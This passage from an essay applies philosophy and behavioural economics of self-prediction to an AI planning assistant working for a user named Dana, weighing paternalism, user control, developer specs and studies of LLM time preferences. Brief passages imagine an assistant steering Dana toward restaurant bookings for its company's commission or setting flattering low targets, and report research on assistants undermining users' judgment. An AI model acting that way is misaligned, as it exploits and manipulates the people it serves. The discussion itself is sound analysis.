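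Schwenkler and Bierson also imagine a billionaire who will make a massive gift to charity if you train for a marathon and finish it. You probably won't train, and registering would mean missing your child's piano recital. White's rule gives the recital no weight as a reason to decline, which they find not credible. Dana's free evenings play the same role in her sister's case, yet it seemed right to ignore them there. Perhaps the difference is that parents owe it to their children to turn up, whereas free evenings are merely pleasant. If so, the verdicts in White's examples also depend largely on what people owe each other.

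Schwenkler and Bierson's account also has a weakness. Unless Dana has a duty to help her sister, she can count her free evenings as a reason to refuse, and she is excused as easily as she is under actualism. Schwenkler and Bierson do think some positions carry such duties. A lecturer whose own student asks for comments on a paper may have to say yes and immediately set up whatever checks will make them write the comments. If nothing would work, the lecturer should resign. Dana may have a similar duty as a sister, although she can't give up that role.

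### What to try first

The accounts so far cover when a second-best plan is acceptable. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) also covers what to try before settling for one. The paper is a draft dated April 20, 2026, so the details may change. Hieronymi presented it to the Aristotelian Society in May.

When you expect to decide badly, her order is roughly this:

1. Find a strategy that gets you the result you wanted. A parent who thinks they should let their child cry, but knows they will give in, can leave the child with their partner. Someone who puts off writing reviews can bet money on finishing one.
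2. If no strategy works, aim for the next-best result and avoid the bad decision. Professor Procrastinate declines the invitation.
3. If you can't avoid the bad decision either, plan for it in a way that limits the harm, like the Pierre who tells the secret before it can do more damage.

The handout for the talk, *Decision and Prediction* (2026), lists another option between the first two: simply resisting the prediction. That may be all Oedipus can do when an oracle tells him that he will kill his father. Hieronymi thinks it would be irresponsible for Professor Procrastinate to do the same, partly because of the risk to others.

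She presents the first step as typically best, and it has exceptions. Dana would do better to decline a $150 job if the only way to get her to finish it is to put $500 at risk.

On the third step, Hieronymi slightly amends White's rule. She thinks the first Pierre goes wrong in the reasons he acts on, whatever his attitude to his own weakness. He knows that impressing people would be a poor reason to tell the secret next month, yet he tells it today to impress people. In her version, the reasons for a second-best plan should be ones you would want to act on if you could count on yourself.

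Hieronymi thinks even the first step is a sign that something is wrong. When all is well, you decide on Sunday what would be best on Wednesday, and you can count on yourself to do it. If you have to hand the child to your partner or bet money against yourself, you are treating Wednesday's decision almost as if it were someone else's. She calls this disunity a defect of agency and an ordinary kind of weakness of will.

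She denies that it is bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for a kind of self-deception about one's freedom. In one form, people pretend that a prediction settles what they will do, so that they have no decision to make. In another, they pretend that a decision will carry itself out without further effort. A parent who leaves the child with a partner does neither. The parent knows that the decision would be theirs and that they would make it badly.

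Hieronymi also argues that predicting your own decisions is harmless in itself, because people do it all the time when things are going well. Someone may agree to testify in court or adopt a child partly because they are certain their resolve will hold. Dana's records can help her in the same way. If they show that she keeps 95% of her morning sessions, she has about a 77% chance of completing five in a row, which is a good reason to take on a job she can do in the mornings.

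### Dana's job, budget and vow

To compare the accounts, suppose that Dana has also vowed to stop smoking. They come out roughly as follows:

| Dana's choice | White | Schwenkler and Bierson | Hieronymi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer Thursday, before she has promised anything | Allowed for the client's sake, but not for the free evenings | Allowed, and both reasons count | Allowed if no strategy would make Friday safe |
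| Take a better job after promising Friday, because she would be late anyway | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Push back a promised date now, to prevent a worse delay | Allowed if it is for the client's sake | Probably needs the client's agreement | Allowed if nothing would get the job done on time |
| Buy a cheap lunch to avoid an expensive takeaway later | Allowed | Allowed, unless the lunch breaks a rule she has set herself | Allowed if she can't simply avoid the takeaway |
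| Go to an expensive dinner, because she will overspend this month anyway | Not allowed | Can be allowed, unless the budget is a rule | Not allowed |
| Bring good cigarettes in case she lapses | Not allowed | Not allowed while the vow is a rule | Not allowed |

The accounts agree on most of what an assistant would do. It can set a cautious date for a new job but can't use Dana's record as an excuse to drop a job she has promised.

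White and Hieronymi differ from Schwenkler and Bierson over a promise that will probably be broken. By Tuesday, Dana has skipped two evenings of work and will probably deliver the translation several days late. She could tell the client now that it will come on Monday, so that the client can plan for it. White and Hieronymi can approve of this, as they do of the version of Pierre who limits the damage. Schwenkler and Bierson say that you shouldn't steal something small to stop yourself from stealing something larger later, just as you shouldn't do it to stop another thief. By the same logic, Dana shouldn't break her promise in a small way to avoid breaking it in a bigger way. She can still ask the client to release her from the Friday deadline, and the client will probably be easier to persuade on Tuesday than on Friday.

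The restaurant budget most clearly tests the difference between a private aim and a promise. Suppose a friend's birthday dinner on the 10th would cost $80, which doesn't fit into Dana's $300 budget. She will probably overspend by the end of the month anyway, and she would enjoy this dinner more than the takeaways she would otherwise buy. For White, this is the same as the pizza case. Schwenkler and Bierson agree with White about the pizza, but their verdict on Leanne suggests that Dana could go if the $300 is only an estimate of what is good for her. She doesn't owe it to anyone to stay within the budget, so she may as well overspend on something she likes.

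If the $300 budget is a rule, they would say the prediction gives Dana no excuse. But a private rule is weaker than a promise in that she can release herself from it whenever she stops thinking it is a good way to manage her money, while her promise for Friday binds her until the client agrees otherwise. This makes the rule easy to give up just when it is supposed to help. An assistant could reasonably ask her to make any changes to the rule in advance, and not while she is looking at a menu.

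White discusses a case that his rule doesn't settle. Patty, a smoker, has decided to quit but keeps an almost full packet of cigarettes, because she will probably relapse and doesn't want to waste $10. She isn't being opportunistic, since saving money doesn't conflict with quitting. But throwing the packet away would help her quit, which makes it what White calls an agency-supporting act. He suggests that people should perhaps ignore, or at least discount, the costs that such an act brings only if they fail. Patty could still keep an expensive ashtray in a cupboard, because that won't make her more likely to smoke.

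White isn't sure we need this second rule, because expected value may give the same answer. If Patty has an 80% chance of relapsing, throwing away the packet has an expected cost of $8. If throwing it away makes her even one percentage point more likely to quit, she should do it as long as quitting is worth more than $800 to her. Either argument is enough reason for an assistant that orders Dana's shopping to take cigarettes off the list.

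### Whether the same rules bind a helper

All these accounts are mainly about people deciding what to do about their own lapses. An assistant is dealing with someone else's lapses, so the rules might not apply to it.

Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, argues that it matters a great deal whether the predicted lapse is your own or someone else's. If someone tells you that you ought to save a drowning child, "I'm not going to" is no answer. So Professor Procrastinate's habits don't change the fact that he ought to accept the invitation and write the review on time. But if he had an assistant who answered his invitations and knew he would procrastinate, the assistant ought to decline. Similarly, you may not have to jump in after a drowning swimmer if a lifeguard is on duty, but you do if you know that the lifeguard won't. Her failure counts as a fact about your situation, even though she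 is wrong to fail.

This would let an assistant use its forecast even if Marušić is right that Dana shouldn't. But it doesn't follow that the assistant can do anything the forecast supports. The assistant writes to clients in Dana's name, and they will hold her to what it says. If limits on hedging disappeared whenever people delegated, Pierre could tell an assistant to leak his friend's secret at the best moment, but that would be no better than leaking it himself.

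Schwenkler and Bierson's account is the easiest to apply to planning assistants. On their view, a promise excludes certain reasons for breaking it, no matter who predicts the lapse. Dana's assistant may consult her record before she promises, as someone advising on a hire would, but it can't use the record as an excuse to cancel afterwards. Someone who isn't acting for Dana has more freedom. The client's assistant could line up a second translator in case Dana is late, because that wouldn't break anyone's promise.

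White's rule is about the attitude people should take to their own flaws, so it doesn't apply directly to software planning around somebody else's. It is still a useful test for the assistant, because the assistant is pursuing Dana's interests. If it declines her sister's request, it should be able to justify this without mentioning the free evenings Dana would gain. An assistant could also be opportunistic on behalf of the company that runs it. Suppose the company earns a commission on restaurant bookings, and the assistant suggests a table because it expects Dana to overspend anyway. The company would be profiting from her weakness, which seems worse than Dana taking advantage of it herself.

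The steps in Hieronymi's ordering carry over to an assistant in different ways. In the first, much as under securitism, the assistant looks for a way to get the work done before it suggests a later date. The assistant isn't divided against itself when it plans around Dana, because it is predicting another person. The third step is harder to carry over. Hieronymi says that people who plan for their own bad decisions may be doing the best they can, given their defects, while "acknowledging and taking responsibility for them". If the assistant makes such a plan alone, Dana hasn't acknowledged any defect.

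It may still help for the assistant, rather than Dana, to hold the fallback plan. If Dana plans what she will do after smoking a cigarette, she may start to treat the cigarette as allowed. The assistant could be ready to remind her the next morning that her vow still stands, without asking her to plan for a lapse.

The assistant also needs information that its logs don't contain. An email to a client shows whether Dana has promised Friday, but neither the budget entry "$300 for restaurants" nor her average of $420 shows whether she means the $300 as a rule or as a rough estimate. On Schwenkler and Bierson's account, the difference determines whether the assistant may help her hedge, so it has to ask her when she sets the budget.

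## The case for letting the user decide

If the assistant has to ask Dana whether her $300 is a rule, it could also ask whether to base its plans on what she intends to do or on what it predicts she will do, and then follow her answer. On this view, Dana can weigh the arguments for each approach herself, and a software company should not decide for her.

A user could choose differently for different plans. She might want the assistant to use its forecast of her lapses when setting client deadlines, because she loses work when she is late, but want her budget to stay at the figure she chose.

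### Means and ends

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a person's own good is never enough reason to force them to do something, though other people may reason with them. One of his reasons was that people know their own circumstances and feelings far better than outsiders. An assistant with a year of records weakens this argument a little, since it may predict better than Dana how many evenings she will work. But its records don't show how much she would mind losing the client, or whether the dinners were worth the extra $120.

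Autonomy may also matter apart from its results. Many people would rather run their own lives somewhat badly than have software run them slightly better.

On the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's standard account, you act paternalistically when you interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and for their own good. Adding spare evenings to Dana's plans isn't paternalistic if she asked the assistant to do it, but it may well be if she didn't. Her consent can cover changes to her own evenings and savings, but it can't authorise the assistant to tell a client that Friday is safe.

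Some help respects a person's aims even when they haven't asked for it. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. In Mill's view, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him choose.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws a similar distinction between paternalism about means and paternalism about ends. Dana wants to keep her client, and a Friday deadline that she has an 8% chance of meeting is a poor means to that end. Suggesting Thursday corrects the means, whereas raising her restaurant budget to $420 replaces her end, which was to spend less.

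The line isn't always this clear. Dana might want to work five evenings a week for its own sake, because she wants to become more disciplined. Then the five evenings are part of her goal, and a plan that needs only three leaves out something she cares about. The assistant can find this out only by asking, which is a reason to let her decide.

### Users who don't expect to lapse

The first serious difficulty is that the people who most need the forecast see the least reason to ask for it. A naive Dana expects to meet whichever date she offers, so she picks Friday and tells the assistant to plan around what she intends to do, even though Thursday has a much higher expected value. A sophisticated Dana would choose the forecast, but she would probably have allowed for her lapses without it.

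People often decline this sort of help. In a study published in 2006, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a Philippine bank that offered customers a savings account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or sum they had chosen, and 28% accepted. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later, and 11% took it up. Not everyone who refused was naive, since some people can't afford to tie up money and some don't need the help.

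Users who accept help may also choose the wrong amount of it. Anett John (2020) studied bank clients in the Philippines who signed up for regular savings instalments and picked their own penalty for stopping. The product raised savings a lot on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and paid the penalty. This is consistent with people knowing they have a present bias but underestimating it, and so choosing a penalty too small to change their behavior.

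A defender of user choice can answer that the assistant should show Dana her record before asking her to decide, because an informed refusal deserves more respect than one based on a mistaken view of herself. How the assistant presents that record also matters. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US four scenarios designed to trigger known biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Some participants saw no AI advice, some had to click for it, some saw it by default, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The advice could reduce bias, but the effect depended on its design and on the bias. The study didn't test present bias, so it can't show which design would suit Dana, but it suggests that a forecast shown on the screen may affect her differently from one hidden in a menu.

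The assistant could also ask what she would recommend to another translator with the same record, since people are less naive about others than about themselves. If she still chooses Friday after all this, someone who believes in user choice has to accept that, provided the client knows the odds.

### Sunday's instruction and Wednesday's

Letting the user decide also requires a rule for when the user's instructions conflict. Suppose that on Sunday Dana tells the assistant to refuse any card payment that would take her restaurant spending above $75 that week, even if she later asks it to allow one. By Wednesday she has spent the $75, a friend texts about dinner, and she asks the assistant to lift the limit.

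Suppose a user locks a plan on Sunday and asks the assistant to change it on Wednesday. The lock is useless if the assistant always follows the latest instruction. But if it always follows the earlier one, it holds the user to a choice they made without knowing what Wednesday would bring.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a starker conflict. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought the wife might reasonably see herself as bound to the young man, for whom the older man can't speak.

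Dana's change of mind is much shallower. Her values haven't changed, and by Thursday morning she will probably agree with Sunday's instruction again. That favours Sunday's instruction if her request is a lapse, but not if she has learned something new. The assistant can't always tell which it is from a message saying "lift the limit".

A waiting period can partly separate the two. In the earlier restaurant example, the user chooses a meal worth 10 on the evening itself because the 12 in lost savings weighs only 7.2. But if a request takes effect only the next evening, the meal is also in the future and weighs 6, less than the savings, so she has no reason to ask. If an old friend is in town for that one night and the meal is worth 30, it weighs 18, so she asks and gets her dinner.

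To compare the three rules, suppose that nine in ten of her requests concern ordinary meals and the rest concern visits from an old friend. She learns of half of those visits a day ahead.

| Rule | Ordinary meal | Visit known a day ahead | Surprise visit | Average loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable lock | She stays home | She misses it and loses 18 | She misses it and loses 18 | 1.8 |
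| One-day wait | She stays home | She goes | She misses it and loses 18 | 0.9 |
| Free exit | She goes and loses 2 | She goes | She goes | 1.8 |

With these numbers, the lock does worse than free exit once she has a good reason for more than a tenth of her requests. The waiting period does better than free exit until that share reaches about 18%. Different stakes would change these thresholds. For money she might need for a doctor or a train home, a single refusal could do more harm than years of overspending, so nobody should put that money behind an irrevocable lock.

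The table counts losses by the weights Dana uses on Sunday, and someone who defends her Wednesday preferences could reject those weights. The waiting period is easier to defend than the lock here, because on Wednesday she also prefers to stay home on Thursday, so nobody has to overrule her preference about Thursday.

One weakness is that a naive Dana, who expects to resist on Thursday anyway, may see no harm in asking on Wednesday for the limit to be lifted, just in case. Then on Thursday she goes out. The assistant could reduce this problem by letting her request an exception for a particular dinner, but not the removal of the whole limit.

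Under British gambling rules, an operator must lower a customer's deposit limit as soon as the customer asks, but a customer who wants to raise it has to wait 24 hours and then confirm. An assistant could copy this by tightening a user's limit immediately and loosening it a day later.

A plan that people are free to leave can work well if few of them do. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi (2004) studied a pension plan in which employees agreed to save more out of each future pay rise and could leave at any time. Of those offered the plan, 78% joined, and 80% of these were still in it at the fourth pay rise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. But leaving a pension plan takes some effort, and inertia probably kept many people in. Dana can leave her budget with one sentence from the door of a restaurant, so she would probably need a delay to get the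 same effect.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should treat users, and both are relevant to Dana's request. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. Human agency is another of the new version's five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

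In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage closest to Dana's case, about a user who might regret an angry email or might see on reflection that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". OpenAI says GPT can raise such considerations but shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. It warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse".

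An assistant that follows the Spec can therefore tell Dana about her 60% and ask whether she still wants to offer Friday, but it can't offer the client Thursday on the grounds that she would eventually agree. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports two other relevant rules. Preferences that GPT infers from context never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level, so Dana's average of $420 can't replace her $300. GPT also shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference, so if Dana lifts the limit this Wednesday, it should still apply unchanged next week.

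None of this settles whether Dana's Sunday or Wednesday instruction should take precedence, because she gave both explicitly. In the 2025 versions of the Spec, a later instruction superseded an earlier one from the same level, and Mowshowitz finds this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Read literally, that means the Wednesday instruction overrides the Sunday lock, and Dana can't lock anything. But the lock was her own decision about exactly this situation, not a prediction by GPT, so honouring it might be more faithful to her intent. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and an example like this one would have been useful.

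The user also doesn't have the last word. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the rules. Instructions from developers, the companies that build products on the model, outrank the user's. The developer of a budgeting app could therefore tell GPT to base its plans on forecasts, whatever Dana prefers. OpenAI defends this chain of command on grounds of autonomy. It argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality for everyone.

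Anthropic published its current approach in January 2026 with *Claude's new constitution*. In the constitution, the company asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, to care about their long-term wellbeing, and not to serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person "would endorse" it on reflection.

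Dana would presumably endorse relying on an assistant to remember her appointments, but she might not endorse one that makes up for her lapses so well that she never becomes more reliable, if she hoped to. On Wednesday, concern for her wellbeing favours keeping the limit, while respect for her right to decide favours lifting it. An appeal to reflection probably supports her Sunday decision, since it is easier to reflect when nobody is waiting for her at a restaurant. But Dana could also reflect for ten minutes on Wednesday and still want to go, and the constitution has no rule about which day's reflection counts.

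The break reminders in Claude's Reflect dashboard, which Bonifacic (2026) recommends in *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard*, avoid the conflict by never locking anything. A reminder tells users what they wanted earlier and leaves the decision to them. Both companies' rules would clearly allow a planning assistant to do the same, though a naive user may well ignore the reminder. Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as these rules describe.

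### Choice engines

In a 2024 paper, *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI*, Sunstein describes "choice engines", AI tools that could go beyond reminders by learning about a person's situation and recommending an option or selecting one by default. A typical case is a car buyer who looks at the price and neglects years of fuel costs. Economists call costs that people impose on their future selves "internalities". A choice engine could show the buyer each car's full cost, or list the car with the lowest total first, and the buyer could still pick another.

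For Dana's dinner, the engine would compare 10 with 12, whereas she compares 10 with 7.2. Sunstein's argument is especially strong for AI because people differ. A tax on restaurant meals would affect everyone, including people with no present bias, while a choice engine could correct Dana and leave her sister alone. Because people differ, he also wants them to keep a good deal of freedom of choice. He warns that self-interested companies could use such tools to exploit biases, and that the AI might itself be biased.

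The best-known objections come from critics of behavioural paternalism in general. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) think that proposals like this assume each person contains a rational agent whose consistent preferences are distorted by psychology. They see no good evidence for such an agent. If Dana's answer depends on which day the assistant asks, there may be no fact about what she really wants beyond those answers. The assistant would then be choosing between them, even if its choice were presented as a correction.

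Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), ask why the patient preference should count as the true one. Someone planning on Sunday may underrate an evening with friends as easily as someone already out with them may overrate it. Rizzo and Whitman also doubt that policymakers can know how strong each bias is, or how much people already do to offset it. Dana's assistant knows far more about her than a government does, but it can't settle either question from its log.

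These objections are strongest when someone else turns the engine on. If Dana sets it up herself and picks the weights, it needs only her own view of which choices she regrets, and it can remain useful even if she has no inner rational agent. But she would still be setting it up on a particular day, so the conflict between what she wants on Sunday and what she wants on Wednesday returns.

### When nobody chooses

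Many users will never change the setting, so the default will determine how the assistant plans for them. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically unless they opted out. Previously, employees had to opt in. Participation rose from 49% to 86%, and many people kept the default contribution rate. A company that ships an assistant with "plan on my intentions" switched on is making a similar choice for its users.

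The company could make Dana choose during setup, but she has no record with the assistant yet and is likely to answer optimistically. Asking her when the first real promise comes up would give her a specific case to consider. Until she answers, the assistant still needs some way to weigh a drawback today against a benefit next month, and if the company doesn't set one, the result will depend on the language model's own tendencies.

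Researchers have started to measure these tendencies. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In the usual formula for such answers, a sum that arrives in D days is worth

sum / (1 + k × D),

so a higher k means more impatience. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, and the models discounted 3 to 8 times less steeply. At 0.013, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today. At 0.003, which is within the models' range, it is worth about $92.

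An assistant using the second figure would put more of Dana's money into savings than she would. That could offset her present bias, but it could equally override her goals, because some people are willing to save less to enjoy life now and will say so whenever they are asked. A low k doesn't show which is happening.

The preference wasn't stable either. Reasoning step by step made a small model more present-biased and a somewhat larger one more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran 960 investment prompts on 30 models, offering $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the first option met the deadline. The small model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Several stronger models, including GPT-5.4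 and the Claude models, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. Today's best assistants probably wouldn't make this mistake, though some of the smaller Claude models relied on a shortcut that failed at longer horizons.

Prompts and changes to a model's internal activity can also shift its preferences. The same researchers added a signal to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that favoured the future and prompts that favoured the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to who the user was or where the user lived. If Dana's assistant behaves similarly, a developer's general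 instruction to "think long term" could affect her plans more than anything about her does.

Another study shows how a model fills in a value that the user hasn't given. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether to accept a payment for a 60-minute delay to a user's appointment. The study varied the user's country across all 193 UN member states and raised the offer from $1 to $25 in 50-cent steps to estimate the payment at which each model switched from no to yes.

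Averaged over the models, the figure was $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa. For Europeans, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about $21 and GLM-5.2 gave about $6. The figures also varied with the prompt's wording. Mistral Large 3 gave continental averages of $9 to $18 under two versions of the prompt, and exactly $25 for every country under a third.

This measures the value of an hour, not present bias, but an assistant needs both numbers to plan Dana's week. The assistant could trade more or less of her free time for money depending on her address and the choice of model, even though she never gave an opinion. A sensible default would let her see and change these weights, and the company should test them with the exact prompts its product uses.

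### Plans that please

The company choosing the default also has an interest in Dana liking the plan. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention and cares more about whether they did what they came for. It also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, and expects people to subscribe if ChatGPT genuinely helps them. A user's satisfaction is decent evidence that a recipe or a piece of code was helpful, but Dana can be satisfied with a plan on Sunday and not find out until Friday whether it worked. She may enjoy hearing that five evenings sounds great, and may not come back to an assistant that gives her an 8% chance.

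Other businesses have made money from the same optimism. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) found that gym members on monthly contracts paid more than $17 a visit, though they could have bought passes at $10 a visit. An assistant could also use forecasts to please people, by setting targets so low that they always succeed.

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) gives some reason to worry about judging assistants by users' approval. The company analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was undermining users' judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgment. Constantin notes that OpenAI instructs its models not to say what they think people want to hear. To apply that instruction to planning, a company could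 ask Dana to rate Sunday's plan the following weekend, once she knows whether the translation went out on time.

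## Whether built-in slack causes more lapses

Dana may work fewer evenings once she sees that her calendar sets aside eleven for a job that needs five, whoever chose the setting. Parents and managers worry about second chances and extensions for much the same reason. If they are right, an assistant that plans for lapses will cause some of them.

### How planning for lapses could feed on itself

Present bias is one reason to expect slack to cause more lapses. Suppose a session takes Dana 10 units of effort and brings a benefit of 20 later, and her β is 0.6. If tonight is her only chance, she works, because the benefit feels like 12 and the effort like 10. If she also has a spare evening tomorrow, she waits, because working tonight is worth 12 − 10, or 2, while working tomorrow seems to be worth 12 − 6, or 6, since she discounts future effort too. If she is naive, she keeps waiting, as she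 did with the tax form, until the spare evenings run out, and then works the last five in a row. In this simple model she still finishes on time, but she has used up her slack watching television, so a fever on any of those last five evenings would make her late.

How much eleven evenings would really lower her follow-through rate is anyone's guess. The lower rates in this table are only illustrative:

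| Follow-through rate | Chance of finishing in 11 evenings | Evenings needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 11 |
| 50% | 73% | 14 |
| 40% | 47% | 18 |

If Dana's rate falls to 50%, a plan that was supposed to have a 90% chance of finishing on time has only a 73% chance. The assistant reads the new rate from her log and extends the plan to 14 evenings. If the extra slack lowers her rate again, to 40%, the assistant has to book 18. The delivery date has then moved from Thursday to Sunday, and then to the following Thursday, although the job still takes ten hours.

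Target drift is the gradual lowering of targets as each plan is fitted to past lapses. Each step looks reasonable because it matches the latest record. Budgets can drift upward in the same way. Dana has a $300 limit but spends $420, which is 40% over. If she would overshoot any limit by 40%, raising hers to $420 would lead her to spend $588.

Drift can stop if the user reacts only weakly to slack. Suppose each spare evening lowers Dana's rate by the same small amount. If six spare evenings lower it by 5 percentage points, the assistant goes from planning 11 evenings to 13 and stays there, because 13 are still enough at the rate that a 13-evening plan produces. If six spare evenings lower it by 10 points, the plan keeps growing after every job.

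Miscounting evenings can produce drift even if Dana doesn't react. Suppose she finishes the job early, after five sessions, and the log counts the other six evenings as skipped. She then seems to have kept only 45% of her evenings, and at that rate the assistant would book 16 for the next job. It should count only the evenings when there was still work to do.

A forecast can also help cause the result it predicts. The philosopher Karl Popper called this kind of influence the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that helped bring about what it foretold. Suppose the assistant wrongly predicts that Dana will keep 50% of her planned evenings and books 14, and she relaxes until she keeps only half. The forecast now matches the results, so checking one against the other won't reveal the mistake. To find it, the assistant would have to give her less slack on some jobs and compare how reliably she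 keeps her planned evenings.

### Thinking about what to do if you fail

The best-known evidence for the fear comes from Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*. In their first experiment, 160 people at an American university unscrambled sentences, and those who did well would get a free energy bar. Before they started, some of them had to think of other ways to find free food on campus, in case they didn't win the bar. They went on to unscramble slightly fewer sentences than the others. Three more experiments with different prizes had similar results:

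| Prize | People | Sentences, with a backup plan | Sentences, without one | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy bar | 160 | 4.21 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| Skipping a five-minute study | 119 | 6.67 | 7.23 | 0.56 |
| Skipping a five-minute study, second version | 368 | 6.80 | 7.14 | 0.28 |
| An extra $1 | 134 | 2.38 | 3.32 | 0.46 |

The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows each difference divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

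The two middle experiments each had a third group. In one, the third group read about easy ways to save five minutes but didn't have to plan anything. In the other, they brainstormed uses for five spare minutes. Both groups did better than the people with backup plans, so neither a less valuable prize nor tiredness from thinking explains the result. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan said they wanted the dollar less, which accounted for about a quarter of the drop in their scores.

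Most of these differences only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the true effects may well be smaller. The prizes were also trivial, such as an energy bar, and someone who could lose a client might not relax as easily.

A bigger problem with applying the results to Dana's calendar is that Shin and Milkman define a backup plan as a plan for a different goal, to be used once the first goal has failed. A spare evening gives Dana another chance at the same goal, and in a further study they found that a second route to the same goal made people more committed to it. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against an assistant that lines up a second client in case the first one leaves than against one that books Saturday as well. Telling the client Thursday while Dana aims for Friday falls between these two cases, since Thursday is an acceptable result if she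 misses Friday.

Shin and Milkman suggest, but didn't test, that a backup plan made by a friend might do less harm than one you make yourself. If so, a backup plan made by an assistant might also do less harm.

Napolitano and Freund, in *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"*, define a backup plan as a second means to the same end, which is closer to slack. In one experiment, 204 people took part in a simulated negotiation with a chemical company. Everyone had a set of arguments about economic benefits, and a randomly chosen half could switch to a second set about chemical disasters. People with the backup averaged 4.42 correct choices out of seven, compared with 4.66 for the rest. In another experiment, 160 people threw ping-pong balls into a bucket, and most of them could switch to tennis balls. Those who could switch landed an average of 3.17 throws out of ten, compared with 3.49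 for those who had only ping-pong balls.

Neither difference was statistically significant, so merely having a backup did no clear harm. But both were in the direction of harm, each with a standardised size of 0.16, and experiments of this size would usually fail to detect an effect that small.

The clearer difference in the negotiation was between people who switched to their backup, who made 3.93 correct choices, and people who had a backup but never used it, who made 5.10. People switched more if they had rated the backup as more useful. This held even when Napolitano and Freund allowed for how the previous round had gone, which matters because people who are losing have more reason to switch. The evidence is still mostly correlational. In that experiment, people who rated their backup highly didn't score significantly worse overall, and the harm showed up only through switching.

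If something similar happens with planned work, a spare evening is risky when it looks just as good as the original. Dana will find it easy to give up Wednesday when a friend texts if Saturday is already in the calendar, labelled as a spare and completely free.

### Longer deadlines and tighter ones

The historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available for it. Elliot Aronson and Eugene Gerard found some support for this in 1966. In their experiment, people given more time than they needed for one task then took longer over a second task that they could do at their own pace.

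Longer deadlines can also stop people from finishing at all. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir (1992) offered students $5 to fill in and return a questionnaire. 60% returned it when given five days, 42% when given three weeks, and 25% when given no deadline. Meng Zhu, Rajesh Bagchi and Stefan Hock (2019) found that a longer deadline makes people think a task is harder, so they put more into it but are also more likely to put it off or give up. But when Stephen Knowles and colleagues (2022) asked people to complete a survey in return for a donation to charity, the response rate was lowest with a one-month deadline and highest with no deadline, perhaps because people take a distant deadline to mean that the task can wait.

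A natural remedy is to divide the job and set a deadline for each part, which the graph model of present bias also recommends. The most famous evidence for this is a 2002 experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, in which people had three weeks to proofread three texts and did best with evenly spaced deadlines. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated it with 124 people and found that the deadlines made almost no difference. They had run nearly the same experiment with 120 people a year earlier and got virtually identical results. The original instructions no longer existed, so they reconstructed some details, but the results still cast serious doubt on the finding.

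Tighter deadlines can backfire. Hyndman and Bisin describe a 2011 study by Burger and colleagues that offered people $95 for logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. In their own earlier experiment, Bisin and Hyndman found that people with deadlines waited until the deadline was close, then discovered that the task was harder than they had expected.

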